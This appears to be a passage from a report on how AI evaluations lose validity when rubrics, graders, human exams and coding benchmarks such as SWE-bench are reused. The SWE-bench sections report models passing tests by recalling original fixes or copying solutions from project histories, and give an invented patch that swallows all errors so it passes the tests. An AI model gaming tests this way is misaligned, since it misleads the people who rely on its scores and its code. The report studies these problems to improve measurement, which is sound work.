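The results depended heavily on the content of the checks and little on presentation or the choice of grader. Most of the model-written checks that failed correct reports required something outside the assignment, such as advice on how to fix a problem. The rule for combining checks also had a large effect. On a slightly larger set of reports, a shorter model-written rubric passed 5.6% of the correct reports when a report had to pass every check, but 69.4% when one failure was allowed.

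The choice of grader did matter when the rubric was vague. The three graders passed 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of the correct reports when they used a general scale for groundedness, completeness and actionability, and only top scores counted as a pass. A general scale is the easiest kind of rubric to reuse on a new task, but this result suggests that its scores depend heavily on which model applies it.

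This implies that a better grader won't fix a moved rubric whose checks don't suit the new task. But the experiment varied rubrics within one task and never moved one to another, and all the graders came from one model family. A study author also wrote the human-written checks to fit the planted problems, which partly explains their high pass rate. The comparison shows how much a rubric's content can matter, but it doesn't show that people generally write better rubrics than models.

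It also assumes that the grader's verdicts depend on the rubric's content. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 healthcare conversations with marking criteria that clinicians wrote for each case. The study used 1,000 conversations with answers from two models, Gemma and LLaMA. A third model rewrote one criterion per conversation to reverse its meaning, and the researchers inspected the rewrites by hand. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then marked the same answer against both versions. An answer that meets a criterion should fail the reversed one, and vice versa, but the verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma's answers and 32.2% with LLaMA's.

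In nearly all the other pairs, the verdict was "not met" under both versions (82.4% of Gemma's pairs and 64.7% of LLaMA's). Some of these verdicts may be correct. If a criterion says "advises seeing a doctor today" and the reversed one says "advises against seeing a doctor", an answer that never mentions doctors meets neither. Checking by hand that the meaning had been reversed wouldn't necessarily rule this out, so 16.8% and 32.2% may understate how well the grader followed the criteria.

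A second test avoids most of this problem. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had a model write one answer to satisfy it and another to violate it. The grader passed the first and failed the second in 37.7% of 493 pairs, did the opposite in 17.8%, and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would give 25%, 25% and 50%, so the grader was better than chance but still poor.

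Rewriting a criterion when adapting a rubric may therefore barely change the marks. Bagaria and colleagues write that limited model capacity is not the cause, but they tested only one fairly small grader, so they can't rule it out. They also didn't move the criteria to a new kind of task. Their results are compatible with those of Asgari and colleagues, whose larger graders answered specific questions about whether a report contained certain facts. In both studies, graders often replied No when a criterion required something the answer didn't contain.

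### Adapting a rubric to the new task

A team that knows its rubric doesn't fit might ask a language model to improve it. Asgari and colleagues tried this without changing the task, having models review the hand-written rubric for ambiguity and gaps over four rounds. In two runs with Opus, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one and 11.1% in the other. Most of the new requirements again concerned advice on fixing problems, which moved the rubric towards the models' own standard for a good report.

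In another experiment, having the model write its own test cases didn't help. It wrote 72 reports with an expected verdict for each, and the grader's verdicts matched at least 71 of them in every round. The rubric still passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports, because the model had written its tests to the same mistaken standard as the rubric.

Showing the model 36 reports labelled pass or fail worked much better. After one revision, the rubric passed 80.6% to 83.3% of the correct reports and still caught the flawed ones. The revision also added a check for any real weakness the report left out, which caught all 12 reports with an omission that the rubric's author hadn't planned for. But when Opus reviewed this improved rubric without labels, it usually deleted that check as too vague. After four rounds, the rubric caught only three of the 12 omissions in one run and one in the other.

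Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, also found that labelled examples help. They treat grading as "criteria transfer", which means carrying the intent of a rubric written for people over to a model whose parameters stay frozen. Their method, RULERS, has three steps:

- A model turns the rubric into a detailed checklist, which then stays fixed for every answer.
- The grader marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and has to back its marks with evidence from the text.
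- A statistical model converts the results to the human scale, using 200 answers that people have already scored.

If four items receive 2, 1, 2 and 0, for example, the answer has 5 of 8 points, or 0.625. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 5 × 0.625, which rounds to 4. Human raters may be stricter and give the same answer a 3, and the last step corrects for this.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level and large disagreements count more than small ones. On a set of student essays, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.46 when it applied the rubric directly and 0.71 with RULERS. Adjusting its direct marks to the human scale, without RULERS's other two steps, gave 0.54. On a set of summaries, however, a simpler checklist method did better than RULERS with both Llama graders.

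These results show that moving a rubric from human graders to a model can change what the marks mean, even on the same task. On a new task, the human-scored examples also no longer match the work being graded. The cutoff score for giving an essay a 5 has no clear meaning for a research report. Hong and colleagues say that a substantially different domain may need a new checklist and new calibration, and they leave transfer between related tasks to future work. Their method also preserves any flaws in the original rubric. In the bridge example, it would apply the check against hedging more consistently.

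### When the grader changes

A *moved rubric* is an unchanged rubric applied to a changed task. A *moving grader* is a person or model that becomes stricter or more lenient, even if the task and written rubric stay the same. This report doesn't count a moving grader as validity drift, because the change is in the instrument. But the result can look the same, because in both cases the score keeps its name while its meaning changes.

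Human graders' standards can shift too. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters can prefer one answer, declare a tie or say that both are bad. Every vote in the study compared two models whose versions were fixed.

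For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the period. It rose in all 14 pairs with plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when voters chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the data as in January.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple rule. If a voter perceives the two answers as having quality qₐ and q_b, and requires at least quality r, the voter rejects both when

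max(qₐ, q_b) < r

A higher r produces more rejections without changing which answer is better. More careful reading would also produce more rejections, because it lowers the perceived quality of flawed answers, and the votes don't show which of the two caused an increase.

The rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English questions, which suggests that harder questions don't fully explain it. It also appeared when Chen and colleagues compared voters with their own earlier votes. People who arrived later were stricter from their first recorded vote. The data contain no question text, so the questions may have changed in subtler ways. The study also can't show whether standards have kept rising since August 2024.

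Across the whole site, including newer models, "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. These shares don't show how much models improved over that period. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win.

This matters when people use human ratings to score a reused benchmark directly. Acceptance rates from 2023 and 2024 reflect different standards, although comparisons between models held up well in 2024. Chen and colleagues removed most of the trend by subtracting the monthly change in votes on other unchanged models. They note that this correction isn't always desirable, because a current measure should reflect users' need for better answers if that need has grown.

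People can also change their standards within a single grading job. *Who Validates the Validators?*, a 2024 paper by Shankar and colleagues on a system called EvalGen, observed that users' criteria shift as they grade and called this "criteria drift" (cited in Asgari and colleagues). A rubric for a new task will therefore probably need revision after its users have read some answers. In the bridge example, a reader might think of asking about outdated estimates only after seeing report A. Unless the readers then regrade the earlier answers, they will have marked the first and last ones by different standards.

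Model graders can change without notice when a provider updates the model or someone edits the prompt. If a product's scores then fall, its developers can't tell whether the product got worse or the grader got stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes regularly having the current grader rescore *anchors*, a fixed set of old human-scored answers mixed in with the new ones. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors' scores, so a shift in those scores suggests that the grader has changed.

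Li's alarm works like a series of bets. For each quality being scored, such as helpfulness, one bet says that the grader has become harsher and another that it has become more lenient. Each bet starts with a stake of 1. After each anchor, the program multiplies the stake on "harsher" by

1 + λ(b − g)

where b is the original average gap between the grader's and the human scores, g is the new gap, rescaled in the same way, and λ is the size of the bet. If the grader hasn't changed, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five qualities and two directions there are ten bets, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring runs. An ordinary significance test repeated after every new observation gave false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

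In one experiment, Li replaced the grader Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most qualities. With 200 anchors and one anchor re-marked for every five new answers, the alarm detected the switch in all 60 runs on chat responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries. When a stricter prompt lowered the scores, the method correctly attributed the drop to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on chat responses and in all 120 on summaries. But the method needs enough anchors. In a test with a simulated harsher grader, 50 anchors and one anchor re-marked for every 20 answers, it wrongly attributed the change to the product in 98 of 120 runs on chat responses.

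Anchors from the old task can't reveal that a rubric doesn't suit the new one. If the team grading bridge reports kept its short factual answers as anchors, a consistent grader would score them exactly as before and still fail report B for hedging. The anchors also reflect the standard people held when they scored them. Li acknowledges that they need refreshing if that standard changes, which the Arena votes suggest can happen within months.

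### Shared metric names

Sometimes only the name of a metric carries over. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks and compares how they define their metrics. Familiar names often cover different things:

| Name | One use | Another use |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct short factual answers (SimpleQA) | Obeying explicit rules (RuLES) |
| Safety score | Not leaking forbidden information (NESSiE) | A weighted score for medical safety (MedSafetyBench) |
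| Refusal rate | Refusing harmful requests (SafetyPrompts) | Refusing safe requests, under the name "over-refusal rate" (OR-Bench) |
| Attack success rate | Every successful attack counts | Successes with the same strategy count once |

A high refusal rate is therefore good on one benchmark and bad on another. The difference can be harder to spot with attack success rates. If 40 of 100 attacks succeed, but all 40 use 2 of the 10 strategies tried, one benchmark could report the share of attacks that succeeded (40%) and another the share of strategies (20%) for the same model. A company that compared the second figure with a competitor's result from the first benchmark would think its model was safer when it might not be.

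Solanke argues that shared names routinely create false comparisons of this kind. Solanke supports this with a set of examples, and acknowledges that a full count of repeated names and conflicting definitions would make the case stronger. The examples also don't show how often readers draw the wrong conclusion.

Changing how a score is defined can alter the result even within one benchmark. NESSiE pairs each case in which a model should withhold information with one in which it should provide it. A model that always refuses would score 100% for safety and 0% for helpfulness. NESSiE also reports a joint score, the share of pairs in which the model handles both cases correctly. A model that scores 80% for both safety and helpfulness could have a joint score anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how often its mistakes fall in the same pairs.

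## Human exams and older question sets given to language models

Researchers can give a language model an exam written for people without changing the questions or the marking. But the examiners could assume many things about human candidates that may not be true of a model.

### What examiners leave out

Examiners want questions that separate strong candidates from weak ones. If a share p of candidates answers a question correctly, the marks on it have a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them succeed but only about 0.01 when 99% do. Examiners tend to leave out questions that nearly everyone gets right, because they take up time and barely separate candidates. A written medical exam doesn't test whether candidates can follow a ten-minute conversation or notice that a patient hasn't answered the question, because nearly all of them can.

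Leaving these skills out of an exam does little harm when the candidates are people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good practice requires medical knowledge and an ordinary skill that the exam omits, that 90% of those who pass have the knowledge, and that the two are independent. If 98% of the people who pass also have the ordinary skill, about 88% of them can practise well (0.9 × 0.98). If only 40% of the models that pass have it, 36% of them can. This gap can exist even if the exam satisfies measurement invariance and measures medical knowledge equally well in both groups. We can conclude more from a person's pass because we already know that people usually have the ordinary skill.

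The AIME, the calculator-free contest that Bean and colleagues use as an example, also leaves out difficult arithmetic. A problem might involve a right-angled triangle with short sides of 20 and 21, so the long side is exactly 29. With short sides of 48,217 and 60,394, the method is the same but the long side is about 77,280.75. The setters lose little by avoiding the second triangle, since a student who can solve the first could solve the second with a calculator.

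A model might know the method but make a mistake in the long multiplication. If it chose the right method 90% of the time, never made mistakes with easy numbers and got difficult arithmetic right 60% of the time, it would score 90% on problems with easy numbers and 54% on problems with difficult arithmetic. The gap would mostly disappear if the model could run a calculator program, so a description of the test-taker should include its tools.

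### Medical exams and patient records

Medical licensing exams are the most important case because people may rely on the results when deciding how to treat patients. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that these exams are proxies for a person's readiness to practice. Examiners have refined them over decades by observing how people perform, and researchers have studied how doctors' scores relate to their later professional success. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exams serve the same purpose for language models.

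Researchers usually test medical models with exam questions. Alaa and colleagues looked at the 100 most cited papers on these models from the previous five years and found that 60% used public benchmarks based on medical exams. The most common was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination.

They then compared MedQA with records from a large academic medical centre. They matched each question to ten notes written by doctors, each with the correct answer, either a drug or a diagnosis, in the patient's assessment and plan. This let them test whether a model that answered the exam question correctly could also make the corresponding decision for real patients.

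| Model | MedQA | Patient cases | Patient cases whose matching question it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between MedQA and the patient cases as modest, but the figures in the table give a correlation of about −0.06, so MedQA was no help in choosing among these seven models. The correlation could be quite different in a larger group. GPT-4's low score on patient cases is also hard to interpret, because the model often gave no answer.

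The last column is slightly more favourable to MedQA. For four of the seven models, the figures are 9 to 14 percentage points higher than overall accuracy on patient cases, so a correct exam answer gave some indication of how a model would do on those cases. Alaa and colleagues stress that the figures are little better than overall accuracy. They should be close to 100% if a correct exam answer showed that a model could apply the same knowledge in practice.

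Some of the gap may come from the matching. Two patients can receive the same drug for different reasons, and Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that a shared answer may not be the best measure of clinical similarity. They present the experiment as a proof of concept.

The content of the exam also differs from practice. Compared with the hospital notes, a larger share of MedQA is about diagnosis and a smaller share is about treatment. The notes also mention many more medical concepts, often irrelevant to the decision. Deciding which facts matter is part of a doctor's job, but exam writers do this for the candidate by including only what is needed.

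### From a written case to a consultation

A doctor also has to obtain those facts from the patient. In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested models on the same cases with and without this step. They took 1,387 diagnostic cases from two exam-based benchmarks and a medical journal, turned each into a structured record, and had three resident physicians correct the records. In one version, a model read the whole record and gave a diagnosis. In the other, it saw only a brief note and could question a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. Another language model played the patient and had the record without the diagnosis.

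All 15 models did worse in the consultation, by 13 to 39 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 67% to 32%. Kimi-K2.5, which came first in both versions, fell from 72% to 42%.

These falls wouldn't matter to someone only choosing the best model if the ranking stayed the same. But written scores can separate strong models from weak ones without helping a hospital choose among the strong ones. The published scores give a rank correlation between the two versions of 0.75 across all 15 models, but 0 among the nine that scored above 60% on the written records. MiniMax-M2.5 was last of those nine on the records and second in the consultations. *AutoMedic* (2025), a similar comparison on six medical question sets, also found that models with high exam accuracy generally remained relatively good in conversation, although two of them declined sharply.

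The written version in Mohamed and colleagues' study was already harder than an exam because it had no answer options. In a separate comparison, removing the options lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 points, and rewriting the cases as structured records lowered it by only a few more points.

The team examined 943 failed consultations from three models to find out what went wrong. In 40%, the model hedged or suggested further investigation when it already had enough evidence for a diagnosis. In 30%, it never asked the questions that human reviewers considered decisive. Some of the hedging might be acceptable in a clinic, where a doctor can order a test and see the patient again, but the grading required a single diagnosis.

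Accuracy was also about 7 to 8 points higher when the simulated patient spoke like someone with the most education rather than the least, even though the medical facts were the same. A written exam can't measure this effect because every candidate reads the same carefully worded description.

It is less clear whether models lose more accuracy than doctors when they move from written cases to consultations. Three resident physicians questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases and diagnosed 48% correctly, compared with an average of 27% for five models. The physicians also needed fewer turns. But *AgentClinic*, an earlier benchmark that also turned MedQA cases into dialogues, reported 54% for three physicians, with a margin of error of 28.5 points, and 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, which converted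 neurosurgery exam questions, concluded that gathering information challenges people as well as models.

Even if models do worse in conversation than on a written exam, the exam may not be less valid for models than for doctors. To show that it is, a study would need to compare doctors and models with similar written scores and find that the models' performance dropped more in conversation. Mohamed and colleagues compared doctors with models only in consultations.

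In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 medical benchmarks, Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that exam scores are misleading proxies for clinical readiness. They report that leading models score 84% to 90% on exam-style tests and 45% to 69% on tests of practice. However, the two ranges come from different models, questions and grading methods. Scores based on a clinician's checklist can be lower than multiple-choice scores simply because the scale is different. The same-case comparison by Mohamed and colleagues is better evidence that exam scores overstate what models can do in a consultation.

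### Models with real patients and students

Models may still be good at consultations even if their exam scores are weak evidence of it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a purpose-built system called AMIE with 100 patients at a clinic in Boston. The developers built it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without further medical training, but gave it separate instructions for each stage of a consultation, including taking a history and checking a possible diagnosis. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched and could intervene.

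Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's record. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included it in 90% of cases, and it was among the top three in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know who had written each list rated AMIE's and the doctors' lists as similar in overall quality, but they considered the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

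The study did not compare its results with exam scores, so it can't show whether exams predict this kind of success. It excluded emergencies, mental health complaints and patients with more than one main complaint. The doctors also received AMIE's list before seeing the patient, which could have influenced both their own lists and the final diagnosis. Even so, the study shows that researchers can observe the capability more directly, with 100 patients and seven supervising physicians.

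A system that can diagnose patients may still not help a person who uses it, and its exam score would not show this. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 medical students, those with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. But in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a randomised pilot, access to a model didn't make teams faster or more accurate in simulated emergencies. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with a model chose the wrong answer. Observers noticed that teams paused to read the model's output and often left decisions to it.

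### Question sets built for earlier models

A benchmark designed for one generation of models can have a similar problem when it is used to test a later one. HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled the models of 2019. Those answers exposed weaknesses in the models of the time, but later models may have different ones.

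*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether HellaSwag and three other commonsense benchmarks still predict anything useful. It also tested a revised version of each, made by other researchers to fix known faults.

| Original | What it asks about | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (2019) | What an ambiguous word refers to | WinoWhat, with paraphrased sentences |
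| HellaSwag (2019) | What plausibly happens next | GoldenSwag, with about 1,500 of some 10,000 items |
| Social IQA (2019) | People's intentions and reactions | A filtered set, with about 1,300 of some 2,000 items |
| Physical IQA (2020) | How objects behave and what they are for | Physical IQA-RUP, with paraphrased items |

Gevers and Daelemans compared the scores with results on eight tasks that depend on unstated knowledge in a fuller context. False Beliefs requires a model to track what a character wrongly believes, and TRIP requires it to follow physical changes through a story. The other six tasks concern emotions, sarcasm, implied meaning, presuppositions, indirect requests and the timing of events in a dialogue. They tested 23 openly available models from six families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and recorded the answer option to which each model assigned the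 highest probability on every question.

The benchmarks predicted performance on False Beliefs and TRIP fairly well, and performance on sarcasm to some extent. For four of the other tasks (emotions, presuppositions, indirect requests and timing), no positive correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Some correlations with the implied-meaning task were negative.

The original benchmarks' rank correlations with accuracy, averaged over the eight tasks, ranged from 0.28 to 0.38. A model's rank typically differed by about six places between a benchmark and a task. Randomly shuffling the 23 models would give an expected difference of 7.7 places, so the benchmark rankings were only a little better than chance on this measure. At most about one of a benchmark's top three models was also in the top three on a typical task.

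Revising the benchmarks didn't make their scores better predictors of performance on the other tasks, though it may have produced clearer questions and more defensible answer keys. Three of the four revised versions ranked the models much as the originals had, probably because the faulty items had affected most models in similar ways. WinoWhat did change the ranking, but its correlation with False Beliefs was only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original WinoGrande.

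Gevers and Daelemans also asked whether the benchmarks measured common sense or only models' general ability. They included tests of grammar, mathematics and science as controls, and one control also predicted performance on False Beliefs. After they accounted for model size, model family and the control scores, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and a task was statistically significant. But 23 models are too few to separate so many influences, so the result doesn't show that the benchmarks measure only general ability.

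A second analysis was more encouraging. It fitted a statistical model to five families of language models and used it to predict the sixth family's scores, repeating this for each family. Success was measured with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average score, and negative for worse ones. With only model size and the control scores, R² for accuracy on False Beliefs was −0.28. Adding the commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For TRIP, it rose from 0.04 to 0.45. For emotions and sarcasm, it stayed negative whichever scores were added. The benchmarks therefore help predict how unfamiliar models will perform, but only on some tasks.

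The benchmarks' names were a poor guide to which tasks their scores would predict. Across all the benchmarks, pairs from the same area correlated less strongly than pairs from different areas, whereas a test that measured social reasoning in particular should predict social tasks better than physical ones. A developer who picked a model for a social task because of its Social IQA score would have little evidence for the choice.

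The contextual tasks are themselves imperfect. The one about emotions had only 31 items, so a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 9 points, which is enough noise to hide a real relationship. All eight also used multiple-choice grading, which doesn't directly test how a model deals with people. On the other hand, the study covered a wide range of models, which tends to make a benchmark look better than it is.

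The study doesn't establish that the benchmarks lost predictive value they once had. Nobody ran the same comparison on the models of 2019, so there may never have been much support for interpreting the scores broadly. Either way, anyone who uses an old commonsense score today needs to check it separately for each task. The newest models in the study date from 2024, and the results could differ for later ones.

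### Grading proofs at the Mathematical Olympiad

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is a better example of a human test applied to AI, because official judges graded an AI system's solutions by the same criteria they used for the students. Google DeepMind announced that its system had solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal.

The grading carried over because students and the AI system both had to write proofs, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it. Expert judges could check each step for gaps. On AIME, by contrast, a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and on MedQA it can choose the right option by eliminating the others. The Olympiad problems were also new, so the system was unlikely to have seen the solutions in training.

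The result is therefore strong evidence that the system could prove those five statements, but a less precise estimate of how often it can solve Olympiad problems. If the six problems were a random sample, five successes would be compatible with a long-run success rate from about 36% to nearly 100%. A correct proof also doesn't show how much computing the system used or how many failed attempts it discarded.

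Olympiad results are weaker evidence of ability in mathematical research. Contestants know that each problem has a solution and that a well-prepared student can find it in a few hours. A research mathematician has to choose a question worth asking, often without knowing whether the answer is yes or no, and may spend months on an approach that fails. Olympiad judges don't grade any of this, because the organisers have already chosen the problems.

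People still expect a student who wins a mathematics olympiad gold medal to do well in research, partly because a teenager who has learned so much in a few years will probably keep learning. That expectation is based on experience with earlier medallists, and an AI system with the same marks won't necessarily do as well in research. The best evidence that a system can do research would be new results that mathematicians have checked and judged worthwhile, along with a record of how much people helped.

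## Code tests and older benchmarks used to grade AI agents

An Olympiad judge can mark any proof, even one that uses an unexpected method. A software test may grade an unexpected solution incorrectly, because programmers often write tests with one particular solution in mind. AI developers rely on tests to grade *agents*, language models that can edit files, run programs and take many steps on their own, because a program either works or it doesn't, whoever wrote it.

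### From a bug fix to a benchmark item

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its items from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. People report bugs or request features in these projects by opening an *issue*. To resolve an issue, a programmer writes a set of changes to the code, called a *patch*, and proposes it in a *pull request*. If the project's *maintainers* approve the patch, they *merge* it into the project. Each SWE-bench item pairs a resolved issue with the pull request that resolved it.

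The tests come from the pull request too. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, some fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in place. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. An agent sees the issue and the old code but not the tests, and it solves the item only if its patch passes all of them.

SWE-bench relies on the tests much more than the original project did. In that project, the tests accompanied one known fix, so they could refer to its details, and maintainers could also read the code before merging it. SWE-bench uses only the tests to determine whether a patch is acceptable, even if the patch looks nothing like the original fix.

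People then began to draw broader conclusions from the scores. A score of 60% means that an agent's patches passed the tests on 60% of the items. But according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the industry widely used the benchmark's 500-item version to measure progress on "autonomous software engineering tasks", and it became a standard metric in announcements of new models. The task had already changed when the tests were used to grade any patch, and treating the scores as a measure of software-engineering ability also changed the claim.

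### A good patch that fails and a bad patch that passes

In an invented item, an agent is given an issue about a calendar program that prints "1 days left" instead of "1 day left". The maintainer's fix adds a function called `choose_plural`, and the tests import that function by name. The agent instead adds a condition to the existing function that prints the message. The program now prints the right text every time, but the tests stop with an error because `choose_plural` doesn't exist. The agent fails the item, although that name never appeared in the issue.

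In a second invented item, a shop's program crashes when it calculates the average price of an empty list of orders. The agent submits this:

```python
def average(prices):
    try:
        return sum(prices) / len(prices)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The tests check that an empty list gives 0 and that prices of 10 and 20 still give 15, so the patch passes. But the patch hides every other error. If somebody enters a price as text, the old program stops with an error message, while the patched program reports an average of 0 and carries on. The maintainer's own fix only checked for an empty list, so nobody had a reason to write a test for a price entered as text.

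### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI knew that the original SWE-bench contained items like the first one. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers to each item, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it reported that it had re-examined 138 of the 500 items (27.6%), choosing those that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked the faults they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 items still had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

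In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests required details of the code that the issue didn't specify. One real item requires a function called `get_annotation`, like `choose_plural` above. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one pull request fixed three related bugs and its tests cover all three, but the agent gets a description of only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

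The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose items that strong models kept failing, and over-strict tests are one cause of such failures. The figure does mean that at least 82 of the 500 items, or 16.4%, are faulty. Epoch AI had been confident that the share was between 5% and 10%, partly because maintainers had merged every fix in the benchmark. Merging is good evidence that the original fixes worked, but it doesn't show that the tests would accept a different working fix. OpenAI was also unlikely to find overly lenient tests among the items it chose, since models tend to pass those tests.

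An agent that failed all 82 faulty items could score at most 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. A model can exceed that limit if it remembers the original fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue didn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django, the project being fixed, might have added such a parameter around version 4.1.

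OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce details of original fixes or issue descriptions. Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse here. When a test demands an arbitrary name, a model that has seen the name in training has a large advantage over one that hasn't, even if both can fix the bug.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. These tasks are longer and more realistic than those in SWE-bench Verified, but both sets come from the history of existing projects. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to validate a specific change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions.

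The 30% figure combines two reviews. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate leaves out any faults there. But the engineers saw only suspicious tasks, which may have made them more likely to judge a task broken.

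*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post based on its writer's audit of the whole benchmark, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, but the two are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks that are too easy to pass. Its engineers named low-coverage tests, which incomplete fixes can pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70%, and would need about 10 more points from broken tasks to reach 80.3%. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes, and others may come from guessing or memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after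 finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Because these flaws can raise or lower a score, adding or subtracting a fixed percentage can't correct it.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

A patch that fixes the bug may still not be good enough to use. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared test results with people's judgement of the same code.

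In the first comparison, reported in METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. It passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR then manually reviewed 15 of the agent's patches and found none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the review is weak evidence about how often a passing patch is ready to merge.

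The review found that all four patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. One had passed even though it didn't implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready to merge, while the issues had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours on average. By that rough estimate, the agent had done a good part of the work.

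METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is stronger evidence because maintainers did the reviewing. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified whether they would merge each of 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 items. It also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, without saying which patches came from people.

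The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their judgement is a noisy standard. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%. The adjustment assumes maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches about as often as good human patches.

After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for the noise in their decisions.

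The gap is even larger when METR converts the scores to time horizons. A model's *time horizon* is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are less stable than its usual ones, because most SWE-bench items take people similar amounts of time.

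METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. It checked this assumption on 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but the two examined different items. OpenAI chose items that a strong model kept failing, whereas METR's 27 were left over from a pilot and a later check in three projects. If over-strict tests are more common than METR found, some of the failed patches were valid and the true gap is smaller.

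The study has other limits. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. They also ignored whether a patch came with proper tests, which made their review easier for the models to pass. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

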